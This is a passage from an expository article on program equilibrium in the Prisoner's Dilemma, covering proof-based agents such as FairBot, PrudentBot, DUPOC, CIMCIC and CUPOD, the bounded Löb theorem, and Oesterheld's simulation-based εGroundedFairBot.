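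The opponent's cooperation must be provable, though. Consider a player that cooperates exactly if PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, this player always cooperates, but PA cannot prove it. FairBot therefore defects and gets 4, leaving the other player with 0. Programmers therefore have a reason to make cooperative programs easy to analyse. In the online discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, one participant suggested that a program could include a proof of its own cooperation in its source code, so that opponents would not have to search for one.

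FairBot cooperates with some programs that work differently, including Oesterheld's simulation-based εGroundedFairBot. Exact copying is enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players, but Oesterheld noted in 2022 that none of these more robust methods was. Barasz and colleagues add that in games with several attractive outcomes, players using programs like FairBot still have to agree on one.

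### PrudentBot

CooperateBot always cooperates. PA can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates and gets 3, although it would have got 4 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot a serious fault. They describe a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating. Many things that do not predict anyone's actions can be described as CooperateBots in this way. If a player cares about the other side's welfare, the payoffs should already include that concern, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

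PrudentBot adds a second test, which uses DefectBot, the program that always defects:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = Cooperate"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = Defect":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 4. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

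The extra axiom is necessary because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would contain such a proof, and FairBot would cooperate. Any proof that FairBot defects must therefore assume that PA is consistent, which PA+1 does. Proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot requires the same assumption. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, FairBot and other PrudentBots would fail the second one, and PrudentBot would defect against them.

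With PA+1, both pass the second test. PA can also verify that they pass, because it can check the proof in PA+1. That leaves only the first test, which is the same as FairBot's, so the five-line argument still works if PrudentBot replaces one or both of the FairBots.

PrudentBot is more sensitive than FairBot to the choice of axioms. Let PA+2 be PA+1 with the further axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 for its two tests does not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. To cooperate, the first program would have to prove in PA+1 that the second defects against DefectBot. That requires proving that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot do. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the paper's authors, recommends keeping PA for the first test and using a much stronger system, such as PA+100, for the second. This version cooperates with more programs and is no easier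 to exploit.

Duclaux and colleagues study a PrudentBot that applies the same limit on proof length to both of its tests. Whether two copies cooperate depends on an unsolved problem in logic, namely how long a proof must be to show that no proof up to a given length ends in a contradiction.

The table shows what happens when the five programs meet, assuming the proof systems are sound. The payoff of the program on the left comes first.

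| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Against four of these five opponents, no program could do better than PrudentBot. The exception is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own copies.

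### Limits on any such program

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two opponents differently even if they provably behave the same way.

The paper proves that PrudentBot needs a test like the one involving DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, so the agent cannot distinguish it from FairBot and must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

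No program is the best choice against every opponent, because for any program X someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues hoped to find a weaker sense in which some modal agent is optimal, but several examples stand in the way:

- TrollBot cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. It rewards CooperateBot and punishes PrudentBot. For any two modal agents that ever act differently, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.
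- JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot and get 4. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot behave identically and a modal agent must treat them alike.
- WaitFairBot is a family of FairBots that use stronger and stronger axioms. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with all but finitely many of them. (The paper states this result with only a sketch of the proof.)

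A participant in the discussion added UnfairBot, which cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program defects against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. PA would have to prove that the agent acts differently towards the two, but the agent would act the same way towards both if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Another participant described a series of programs against which PrudentBot does worse than FairBot. The program at level 0 is CooperateBot. Each program at a higher level simulates how its opponent would act towards the program one level below, and copies that action. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, which defects in return, and the same happens at every higher level. PrudentBot gets 4 at level 0 and 1 at every other level, whereas FairBot gets 3 every time. LaVictoire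 was willing to accept these lower payoffs unless such programs were more common than CooperateBots, which he regards as naturally occurring.

Barasz and colleagues make a similar argument about TrollBot and JustBot, which they do not expect to arise naturally. They consider PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents it might realistically meet, but they could not make this judgement precise. They leave open whether a useful definition of an optimal modal agent exists.

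### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

A critic in the same discussion argued that cooperation among FairBots is less stable than cooperation among CliqueBots. The argument concerns a large population of programs that meet at random, in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. If everyone is a CliqueBot, any program with a different text gets at most 1 and dies out. If everyone is a FairBot, a CooperateBot gets 3 like all the others, so CooperateBots can accumulate by chance.

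Let *c* be the share of CooperateBots, with FairBots making up the rest. A newly arrived DefectBot gets 4 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, for an average of

4*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 3*c*.

This is more than 3 if *c* is above 2/3. From then on DefectBots spread, and the critic expected the population to end up in mutual defection.

PrudentBot seems to solve the problem, because a CooperateBot gets 0 in a population of PrudentBots and cannot spread. The critic replied that FairBots can still replace PrudentBots, since the two get 3 from each other and from their own kind. CooperateBots could then accumulate as before, though this would take longer because they do worse than FairBots as long as any PrudentBots remain.

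The critic also objected that PrudentBot fails to punish most exploitable programs. For example, a program that defects only against DefectBot's exact text passes both of PrudentBot's tests and gets 3, but anyone can exploit it by submitting DefectBot with an extra space.

The weakest part of the objection is the claim that the population ends in mutual defection. Suppose it consists of FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots, with shares *f*, *c* and *d*. A FairBot gets 3*f* + 3*c* + *d* on average and a DefectBot gets *f* + 4*c* + *d*, so the FairBot is ahead by 2*f* − *c*. DefectBots outperform FairBots only while there are more than twice as many CooperateBots as FairBots. As DefectBots spread, they reduce the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots, because a CooperateBot gets 0 from them and a FairBot gets 1. Eventually FairBots regain the advantage, unless they die out first.

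Duclaux and colleagues simulated a similar process with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and a FairBot with a limit on proof length. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. In some, only the FairBots survived. In most, they coexisted with CooperateBots and a tit-for-tat program, but enough FairBots remained to keep defectors out. A program's share in these simulations changes only when its payoff differs from the average, so they leave out the random drift that the critic's argument depends on.

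## DUPOC, CIMCIC and CUPOD: proof search with a length limit

No computer can run FairBot, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A search through all possible texts, shortest first, will eventually find a proof if one exists. But there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so against DefectBot the search never ends and FairBot never returns an action.

A limit on the length of the proof removes this difficulty. There are only finitely many texts of at most *k* characters, so a program can check them all and stop. With such a limit, FairBot becomes DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

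```
DUPOC_k(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows "opponent(DUPOC_k) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies DUPOC and two related programs, CIMCIC and CUPOD. The length limit *k* affects what these programs do. With *k* = 10, DUPOC defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof of CooperateBot's behaviour fits into ten characters. A limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for such a simple opponent.

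Like FairBot, DUPOC is unexploitable for every *k*. If *k* is too low, it misses chances to cooperate, but it never gets a payoff of 0.

### Why two copies seem bound to defect

Suppose both players submit DUPOC with the same large *k*. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the other copy cooperates. One way to prove this is to write out the other copy's proof and verify it line by line, but the result is longer than the proof it contains. If the other copy's proof has the same form, it must contain a shorter proof in turn, and so on without end. So it seems that both searches will reach the limit without finding a proof.

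Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the copies would defect.

The argument for two FairBots uses Löb's theorem to show that a proof of mutual cooperation exists. But the theorem gives no limit on the proof's length, and DUPOC can't use a proof of more than *k* characters, so the argument doesn't show that DUPOC will cooperate.

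### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that takes length into account. He published it in 2019, after a 2016 preprint, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. In its simplest form, the theorem is:

If the system proves that □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all *k* above some value, then it proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* above some value.

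The second value may be larger than the first. In the general form, a computable function *f*(*k*) can replace the limit *k* in the condition, as long as it eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of the logarithm of *k*.

The theorem also requires a proof system that can describe any computable function, abbreviate long expressions, and write the number *k* in about log *k* symbols, as binary notation does. The system must also be able to verify its own proofs efficiently. Critch and colleagues assume that if a statement has a proof of *n* characters, the system can prove that such a proof exists in at most *e* × *n* characters, where *e* is a constant. The 2016 preprint allows the length of this second proof to grow faster than linearly with *n*, but *f*(*k*) then has to grow faster too.

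To apply the theorem, let *p*(*k*) be "DUPOC with limit *k* cooperates with a copy of itself". If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. The condition □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) therefore follows from the program's definition, and the system can prove it for every *k*. By the theorem, two copies cooperate when *k* is large enough, so each player gets 3.

The proof of the theorem shows how the copies escape the regress. Let *m* be much smaller than *k* but much larger than log *k*, for example the square root of *k*. By a technique similar to a quine, one can construct a statement ψ(*k*) that is equivalent to "if ψ(*k*) has a proof of at most *m* characters, then *p*(*k*)". The argument then runs as follows:

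1. Suppose ψ(*k*) has a proof of at most *m* characters. The system can verify this proof in at most *e* × *m* further characters.
2. The system now has a proof of ψ(*k*) and a proof that ψ(*k*) has a short proof. Together they give *p*(*k*). The combined text has about *m* + *e* × *m* characters, plus some multiple of log *k*, which is less than *k* if *k* is large.
3. So *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters. By the theorem's condition, *p*(*k*) is true.
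4. Lines 1 to 3 show that if ψ(*k*) has a proof of at most *m* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. This is equivalent to ψ(*k*), so they amount to a proof of ψ(*k*).
5. That proof covers all large *k* at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular *k* adds only about log *k* characters, and the total is less than *m* if *k* is large. So ψ(*k*) does have a proof of at most *m* characters, and *p*(*k*) follows.

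One general argument covers both copies, so neither has to retrace the other's search. The argument's length hardly depends on the limit *k*. Raising *k* from a million to a trillion allows proofs a million times as long, but writing *k* in binary takes only 40 digits instead of 20.

The theorem does not give the value of *k* at which cooperation begins. Critch and colleagues' list of open problems includes a version of the theorem that would track proof lengths.

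The players don't have to agree on a limit. Critch proves in a preprint that two different "*G*-fair" programs cooperate if both their limits are high enough. A *G*-fair program cooperates whenever a proof of at most *k* + *G*(*ℓ*) characters shows that the opponent cooperates, where *ℓ* is the length of the opponent's code. *G* is an increasing function because proofs about longer programs tend to be longer. Critch and colleagues note that the limit gives programmers another reason to write clear code, because a program isn't rewarded for cooperating if its cooperation takes too long to prove.

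### CIMCIC

CIMCIC stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation":

```
CIMCIC_k(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
       "if CIMCIC_k(opponent) = Cooperate, then opponent(CIMCIC_k) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

DUPOC needs a proof that the opponent cooperates, whereas CIMCIC needs only a proof that the opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. In logic, this conditional is false only when CIMCIC cooperates and the opponent defects. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only if it has proved the conditional, which means the opponent cooperates too.

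Two CIMCICs, each ready to cooperate if the other will, do cooperate when *k* is large. Let *p*(*k*) be "both copies cooperate". A proof of *p*(*k*) with at most *k*/2 characters needs only a few more lines to become a proof of the conditional that each copy searches for, and for large *k* the longer proof still fits within the limit. Each copy would then find a proof of the conditional and cooperate. A short proof of *p*(*k*) would therefore make *p*(*k*) true, so by the bounded theorem *p*(*k*) holds for all large *k*. The same reasoning shows that CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other.

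Oesterheld examines CIMCIC and DUPOC against εGroundedFairBot, which usually runs its opponent's program and copies the action. Both end up cooperating, but they rely on different proofs. CIMCIC only has to prove that if it cooperates, εGroundedFairBot does too. This follows directly from εGroundedFairBot's definition, so CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem. DUPOC has to prove that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, which depends on whether DUPOC itself cooperates, so its proof needs Löb's theorem.

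### CUPOD

CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", gives the opponent the benefit of the doubt:

```
CUPOD_k(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows "opponent(CUPOD_k) = Defect":
        return Defect
    else:
        return Cooperate
```

CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects, so it never takes advantage of a cooperator. By the same reasoning that misled most of the audience about DUPOC, one would expect two copies of CUPOD to cooperate, because each would reach the search limit without finding a proof that the other defects.

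Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other if *k* is large. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that CUPOD with limit *k* defects against its own copy. If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, CUPOD finds it and defects, so □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) is again true by definition. The theorem then gives *p*(*k*) for all large *k*, and each player gets 1. The theorem applies to any outcome that the programs would bring about if they found a proof of it, which is cooperation for DUPOC and defection for CUPOD.

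A high enough limit therefore hurts a pair of CUPODs and helps a pair of DUPOCs. If *k* is too small for any useful proof, two CUPODs cooperate and get 3 points each, while two DUPOCs defect and get 1 each. Once *k* is large enough, the CUPODs defect and get 1 point each, while the DUPOCs cooperate and get 3.

Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large *k* it defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues state that it cooperates. The conditional "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is automatically true when DIMCID defects, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional and make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID does defect. CIMCIC avoids this problem because a proof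 that it defects would make it cooperate.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. Each program looks like the other with cooperation and defection exchanged. To conclude from this symmetry that they take opposite actions, one would also have to show that the exchange preserves the lengths of proofs. That could fail if, for example, the proof system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, because a statement about one action might then have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about the other.

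Duclaux and colleagues construct a proof system in which this cannot happen. It consists of Peano arithmetic and two extra symbols, one for each action. An additional axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. If someone exchanges the two action symbols throughout a valid proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length. (Statements refer to programs by code numbers, which such an exchange would normally leave unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name in a way that turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's when the symbols change places.)

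When DUPOC and CUPOD have the same limit, DUPOC defects and gets 4, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. To see why, suppose DUPOC finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. Swapping the symbols for cooperation and defection turns this into an equally long proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD. CUPOD would find that proof and defect, which contradicts the first proof. Since the system proves only true statements, DUPOC's search must fail, and by the same argument so must CUPOD's. Unlike the results from Löb's theorem, this one holds for every *k*.

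The table gives the payoffs for large *k* when all programs have the same limit, with the payoff of the program on the left first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC | CIMCIC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **CIMCIC** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | unknown |
| **CUPOD** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | unknown | 1, 1 |

CUPOD therefore cannot be part of any program equilibrium in this system. DUPOC earns 4 against it, so any best reply must also earn 4, which leaves CUPOD's owner with 0. The owner would then do better by switching to DefectBot, which always earns at least 1.

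### What Lean has checked

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, as DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote theirs in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only after a small core program has checked every step. Their formal version includes the bounded Löb theorem, the cooperation of two DUPOCs and the result for DUPOC against CUPOD.

It is about 159,000 lines long. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in roughly two months. The agents' reliability matters little, because Lean checks their proofs. But Lean cannot check whether the definitions capture what people mean by a program or a proof length. Readers have to judge that themselves, and Duclaux and colleagues have reduced the task to checking ten definitions built on an existing logic library.

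About 96,000 of the lines go toward proving that the system can verify its own proofs in a reasonable length. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of the verification grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because *m* in the Löb argument can be far smaller than the square root of *k*, such as a fixed power of log *k*.

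### Proving that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues consider twelve programs, which can meet in 78 pairings, including each program with a copy of itself. They determine the outcome of 69. In the other nine, one program's action depends on whether it can prove, within its limit, that another program's search fails.

Some true statements about a program's behavior have no proof within the length limit. For example, a program could look for a proof of at most *k* characters that it defects against a copy of itself, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate, making the proved statement false. The program therefore defects, but no proof of at most *k* characters shows this.

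One of the nine undecided pairings is DUPOC against a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD's. DUPOC's text is different, so the other program's search fails and it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC must prove that this search fails. A proof that checks every text of at most *k* characters would be far too long. A shorter one would have to show that no proof of roughly *k* characters reaches a contradiction, since a contradiction makes every statement provable.

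Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof that no contradiction can be proved in *n* characters or fewer must have at least *n*^ε characters, for some ε above 0. It is not known whether about *n* characters are enough. If DUPOC's proof fits within its limit, both programs cooperate. Otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 4. The outcome of CIMCIC against CUPOD depends on two such questions. Both could cooperate, both could defect, or CUPOD could cooperate while CIMCIC defects.

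The uncertainty only slightly affects the evolutionary simulations in the same paper. Every population ended in full cooperation under the assumption that the proofs in question do not fit within the length limit. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of 1,000 populations did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped.

### The cost of searching

Even when the outcome is certain, the programs can take too long to run in practice. Critch and colleagues' sample code searches for proofs by trying texts in alphabetical order, using 100 different characters. There are 10²⁰ texts of ten characters, so a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all, and useful proofs are much longer.

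Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems do not depend on the order of the search. If both DUPOCs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Proof assistants such as Coq and HOL use rules of thumb to find proofs quickly. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs built with such tools could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues still consider the full search impractical, and determine what the programs do by proving theorems about them rather than running them.

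A better search order helps only if a proof exists, because DUPOC must check every text up to the length limit before it defects. A practical version would give up after a fixed time. This is safe for DUPOC, which then defects, but CUPOD would cooperate, so an opponent could exploit it by being hard to analyse. Programs that try only a few likely proofs also have a milder form of CliqueBot's problem, because their programmers must anticipate similar arguments. How far two implementations can differ and still cooperate is part of the open problem.

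### Neural networks, special-purpose code and institutions

A large neural network is a much harder opponent. One can prove what it outputs for a given input by writing out every arithmetic step, but this only records a run of the network. The Löb argument requires a short proof of something more general, that the network would cooperate if a suitable proof existed. It is not obvious how to start such a proof from billions of numerical weights. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their small programs and large networks, and expect some help from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network.

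Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that allows for random behaviour. It looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. For large *k* and *q* of at least 1/2, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or 80% if *q* is 0.9. The program still needs a proof about the probability, which may be no easier to obtain for a network than a proof of certain cooperation.

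A more promising approach is to let code written to be easy to verify make the decision. Researchers have used HOL to verify the core of an operating system, so proofs about substantial programs are possible when the programs suit the method. A network could still do other work, provided that it cannot override the code that chooses the action.

Critch and colleagues also apply the idea to human institutions. Suppose two organisations each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. They inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, then sign a joint statement predicting that both will cooperate. Members of each organisation read the statement, conclude from the inspection records that the other side will cooperate, and so cooperate too. The statement is not a contract and contains no penalties. Its reasoning is circular in the same way as the reasoning that makes two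 DUPOCs cooperate.

Organisations that resemble CUPOD face the opposite danger. They may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, so opening their records could lead both to defect. Critch and colleagues advise such organisations to adopt policies more like DUPOC's before becoming transparent.

So far this is an analogy rather than a theorem. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem has a simpler proof with the same structure as the joint statement, but they do not have one. Also, unlike a program's text, an organisation's rules do not completely determine its actions, because the rules leave room for judgement and staff can change their minds after the inspection.

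## Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot: cooperating by simulation

Proving how a large neural network will act may be impossible in practice, but anyone with a copy can run it. Cooper and colleagues count this as an advantage of simulation, in which a program runs its opponent's code and responds to the resulting action. Simulation also does not depend on the exact text of the code, so an extra space, which would stop CliqueBot from cooperating, makes no difference.

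A program that simply copies its simulated opponent works if the players submit their programs one after the other, because the second player, knowing that the first has submitted a copier, does best to submit a program that cooperates. If both submit copiers, however, neither program ever returns an action. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld removes this problem with a small chance of cooperating without looking:

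```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(εGroundedFairBot)
```

Here ε is a number that the programmer chooses, such as 0.1.

### A run between two copies

Let both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each call draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1. A run of Player 1's program might go like this:

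1. Player 1's program draws 0.42, so it runs Player 2's program on its own text.
2. The simulated copy of Player 2's program draws 0.77, so it runs Player 1's program in turn.
3. This copy of Player 1's program draws 0.03 and cooperates.
4. The program in step 2 copies that action, and the program in step 1 copies it again. Player 1 cooperates.

The computer runs Player 2's program separately, with fresh random draws. That run may stop at once or after thirty calls, but it also ends in cooperation. Neither program contains an instruction to defect, so cooperation is the only action either can copy. Both players therefore get 3 for any ε above 0.

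Each call ends the chain with probability ε, so a run needs more than *n* calls with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1, this is 35% for ten calls, 0.5% for fifty and about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred. The probability shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, so the program halts with probability 1, though it would run forever if every draw were above 0.1.

The first call always happens, the second happens with probability 1 − ε, the third with probability (1 − ε)², and so on. The expected number of calls is the sum

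1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε,

or ten calls at ε = 0.1, made up of the original run and nine simulations. It is enough for one of the two programs to have a positive ε. If Player 1 submits the plain copier and Player 2 uses ε = 0.1, only every second call can end the chain, and Player 1's run takes 20 calls on average.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld for the podcast AXRP, thought this wasteful. He said in *49* (2026) that two proof-based programs need only the time it takes to prove Löb's theorem, while two copies of εGroundedFairBot go back and forth for longer the smaller ε is. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that gives the program in five lines of Python, also lists long run times among the program's weaknesses. Oesterheld agreed with Filan, but suggested that a good compiler could remove most of the run time. After recognising the opponent as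 another εGroundedFairBot, the compiler could draw the depth of the chain directly instead of making the calls. It might even detect that every chain ends in cooperation and return that at once. The compiler would need to find a few specific kinds of proof, but not to search for proofs in general.

### Why defecting does not pay

Now let Player 1 keep εGroundedFairBot while Player 2 submits some other program, which cooperates against it with probability *p*. Player 1's program cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates Player 2's program, which cooperates in the simulation with the same probability *p*, because it has the same text and the same input as in the real run. Player 1 therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the payoff formula gives Player 2

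1 + 3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 1 + 3ε + *p*(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, this payoff rises with *p*, so Player 2 does best by always cooperating, which earns 3. At ε = 2/3, Player 2 earns 3 whatever *p* is, and mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium. Above 2/3, Player 2 does better by defecting. The two players need not choose the same ε. In his 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld states the result for any two values up to 2/3, provided at least one is positive.

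A small ε deters defection better but takes longer to run:

| ε | Average calls between two copies | DefectBot's payoff against εGroundedFairBot | εGroundedFairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.33 |

Unlike FairBot, εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with a defector, so it can earn less than the minimax payoff of 1, as the last column shows. The loss is small, at 0.1 points when ε = 0.1.

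The word "robust" in the paper's title has no formal definition. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at one of his conference posters found it strange that nobody had turned robustness into a solution concept like Nash equilibrium.

### A repeated game inside a single run

Oesterheld compares εGroundedFairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. The payoffs match exactly against an opponent that cooperates with the same probability *p* in every round. If each round counts 1 − ε times as much as the one before and the weights add up to 1, the first round has weight ε and the later rounds together have weight 1 − ε. Tit for tat cooperates for certain in the first round and with probability *p* after that, so its weighted average probability of cooperating is ε + (1 − ε)*p*. A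 constant defector earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which averages 1 + 3ε. The threshold for deterring defection also matches that of grim trigger in the repeated game, which requires a discount factor γ of at least 1/3. With γ = 1 − ε, this means ε is at most 2/3.

εGroundedπBot turns other strategies into programs in the same way. A policy π consists of an opening action and a response to each action that the opponent might take, and either may be random:

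```
επBot(opponent):          # short for εGroundedπBot
    with probability ε:
        return π's opening action
    otherwise:
        return π's response to opponent(επBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, the innermost simulation corresponds to the first round. Each program further out acts one round later and sees only the opponent's latest action. Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies they are based on, such as exploitability, the amount by which an opponent can outscore the strategy's user. DefectBot beats εGroundedFairBot 1.3 to 0.9 at ε = 0.1, and a constant defector beats tit for tat by the same margin.

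The generalisation is useful in games with more than two actions. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of two AI agents behind a joint service, the bonus for choosing the lower quality drives both from 7 to 0. If π opens with 7 and otherwise copies the opponent, two programs that use it both choose 7 and get 9 each. A player who always chooses 6 gets 10 when the other program makes its opening move and 8 when it copies the 6, for an average of 8 + 2ε. This is less than 9 if ε is below 1/2. Lower qualities earn still less, and a random mixture of qualities doesn't help either.

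Oesterheld also mentions policies that respond slightly more cooperatively than the opponent acted, to lead both sides gradually to a better outcome. But a policy that answered 6 with 7 would let a player who always chose 6 collect 10. NicerBot, a relative of εGroundedFairBot, has the same problem. It cooperates with a probability ε higher than the one it expects from its opponent, and *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* objects that it is not a best response to itself. An opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε still gets NicerBot's full cooperation, and earns 3 + ε. Cooperating slightly less doesn't work against εGroundedFairBot, because any reduction in the opponent's cooperation shows up in the simulations.

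### Payoffs out of reach

Cooper and colleagues point out that even with two players, these programs cannot reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. One example is the earlier agreement in which Player 1 cooperates half the time and Player 2 always does, for payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5. Player 2's program sees one simulated action by Player 1, and half the time that action is defection. Since the agreement requires Player 2 to cooperate every time, the program must cooperate in its opening move and after seeing either action. This makes it equivalent to CooperateBot, so Player 1 can defect every time and get 4. Tennenholtz's program can enforce the agreement because it reads the probability in the opponent's text.

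The same argument rules out every efficient outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma except mutual cooperation. An outcome is efficient only if at least one player always cooperates, since otherwise both could gain by cooperating a little more. If the other player cooperates only sometimes, the player who always cooperates again has no way to punish. If the other player never cooperates, the player who always cooperates gets 0 and would rather defect.

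This rules out the uneven splits that the players might otherwise disagree over, but many inefficient equilibria remain. For example, when ε = 0.1, a policy could cooperate with probability 1/15 in its opening move and after a defection, and with probability about 0.44 after cooperation. Every opponent earns exactly 1.2 against this program, because the program's response makes up for whatever the opponent loses by cooperating. When two copies play, each cooperates one time in ten, and neither player can gain by switching programs.

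Strategies that need a longer memory are also impossible. Grim trigger depends on whether the opponent has ever defected. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it depends on both players' last actions. To get this information, a program would need to run several simulations per call. If its opponent did the same, the simulations would multiply faster than the random draws could end them. The same problem arises in games with three or more players.

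### Cooperation between different kinds of program

FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot all cooperate with copies of themselves. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld asks whether they also cooperate with one another, since two programmers who both want robust cooperation might choose different methods. They do, with one adjustment to PrudentBot. (The note calls FairBot DUPOC and leaves aside the limit on proof length.)

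To see this for FairBot and εGroundedFairBot, let F be the statement "FairBot cooperates with εGroundedFairBot" and E the statement "εGroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot". Peano arithmetic can prove each line:

1. □E → F. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does.
2. F → E. εGroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action, so it cooperates in both cases if FairBot does.
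3. □E → E. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. E. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 3.

FairBot therefore finds a proof of E and cooperates, and εGroundedFairBot cooperates too. The proof resembles the one for two FairBots because, as Oesterheld explains, playing against εGroundedFairBot is much like playing against a copy of oneself.

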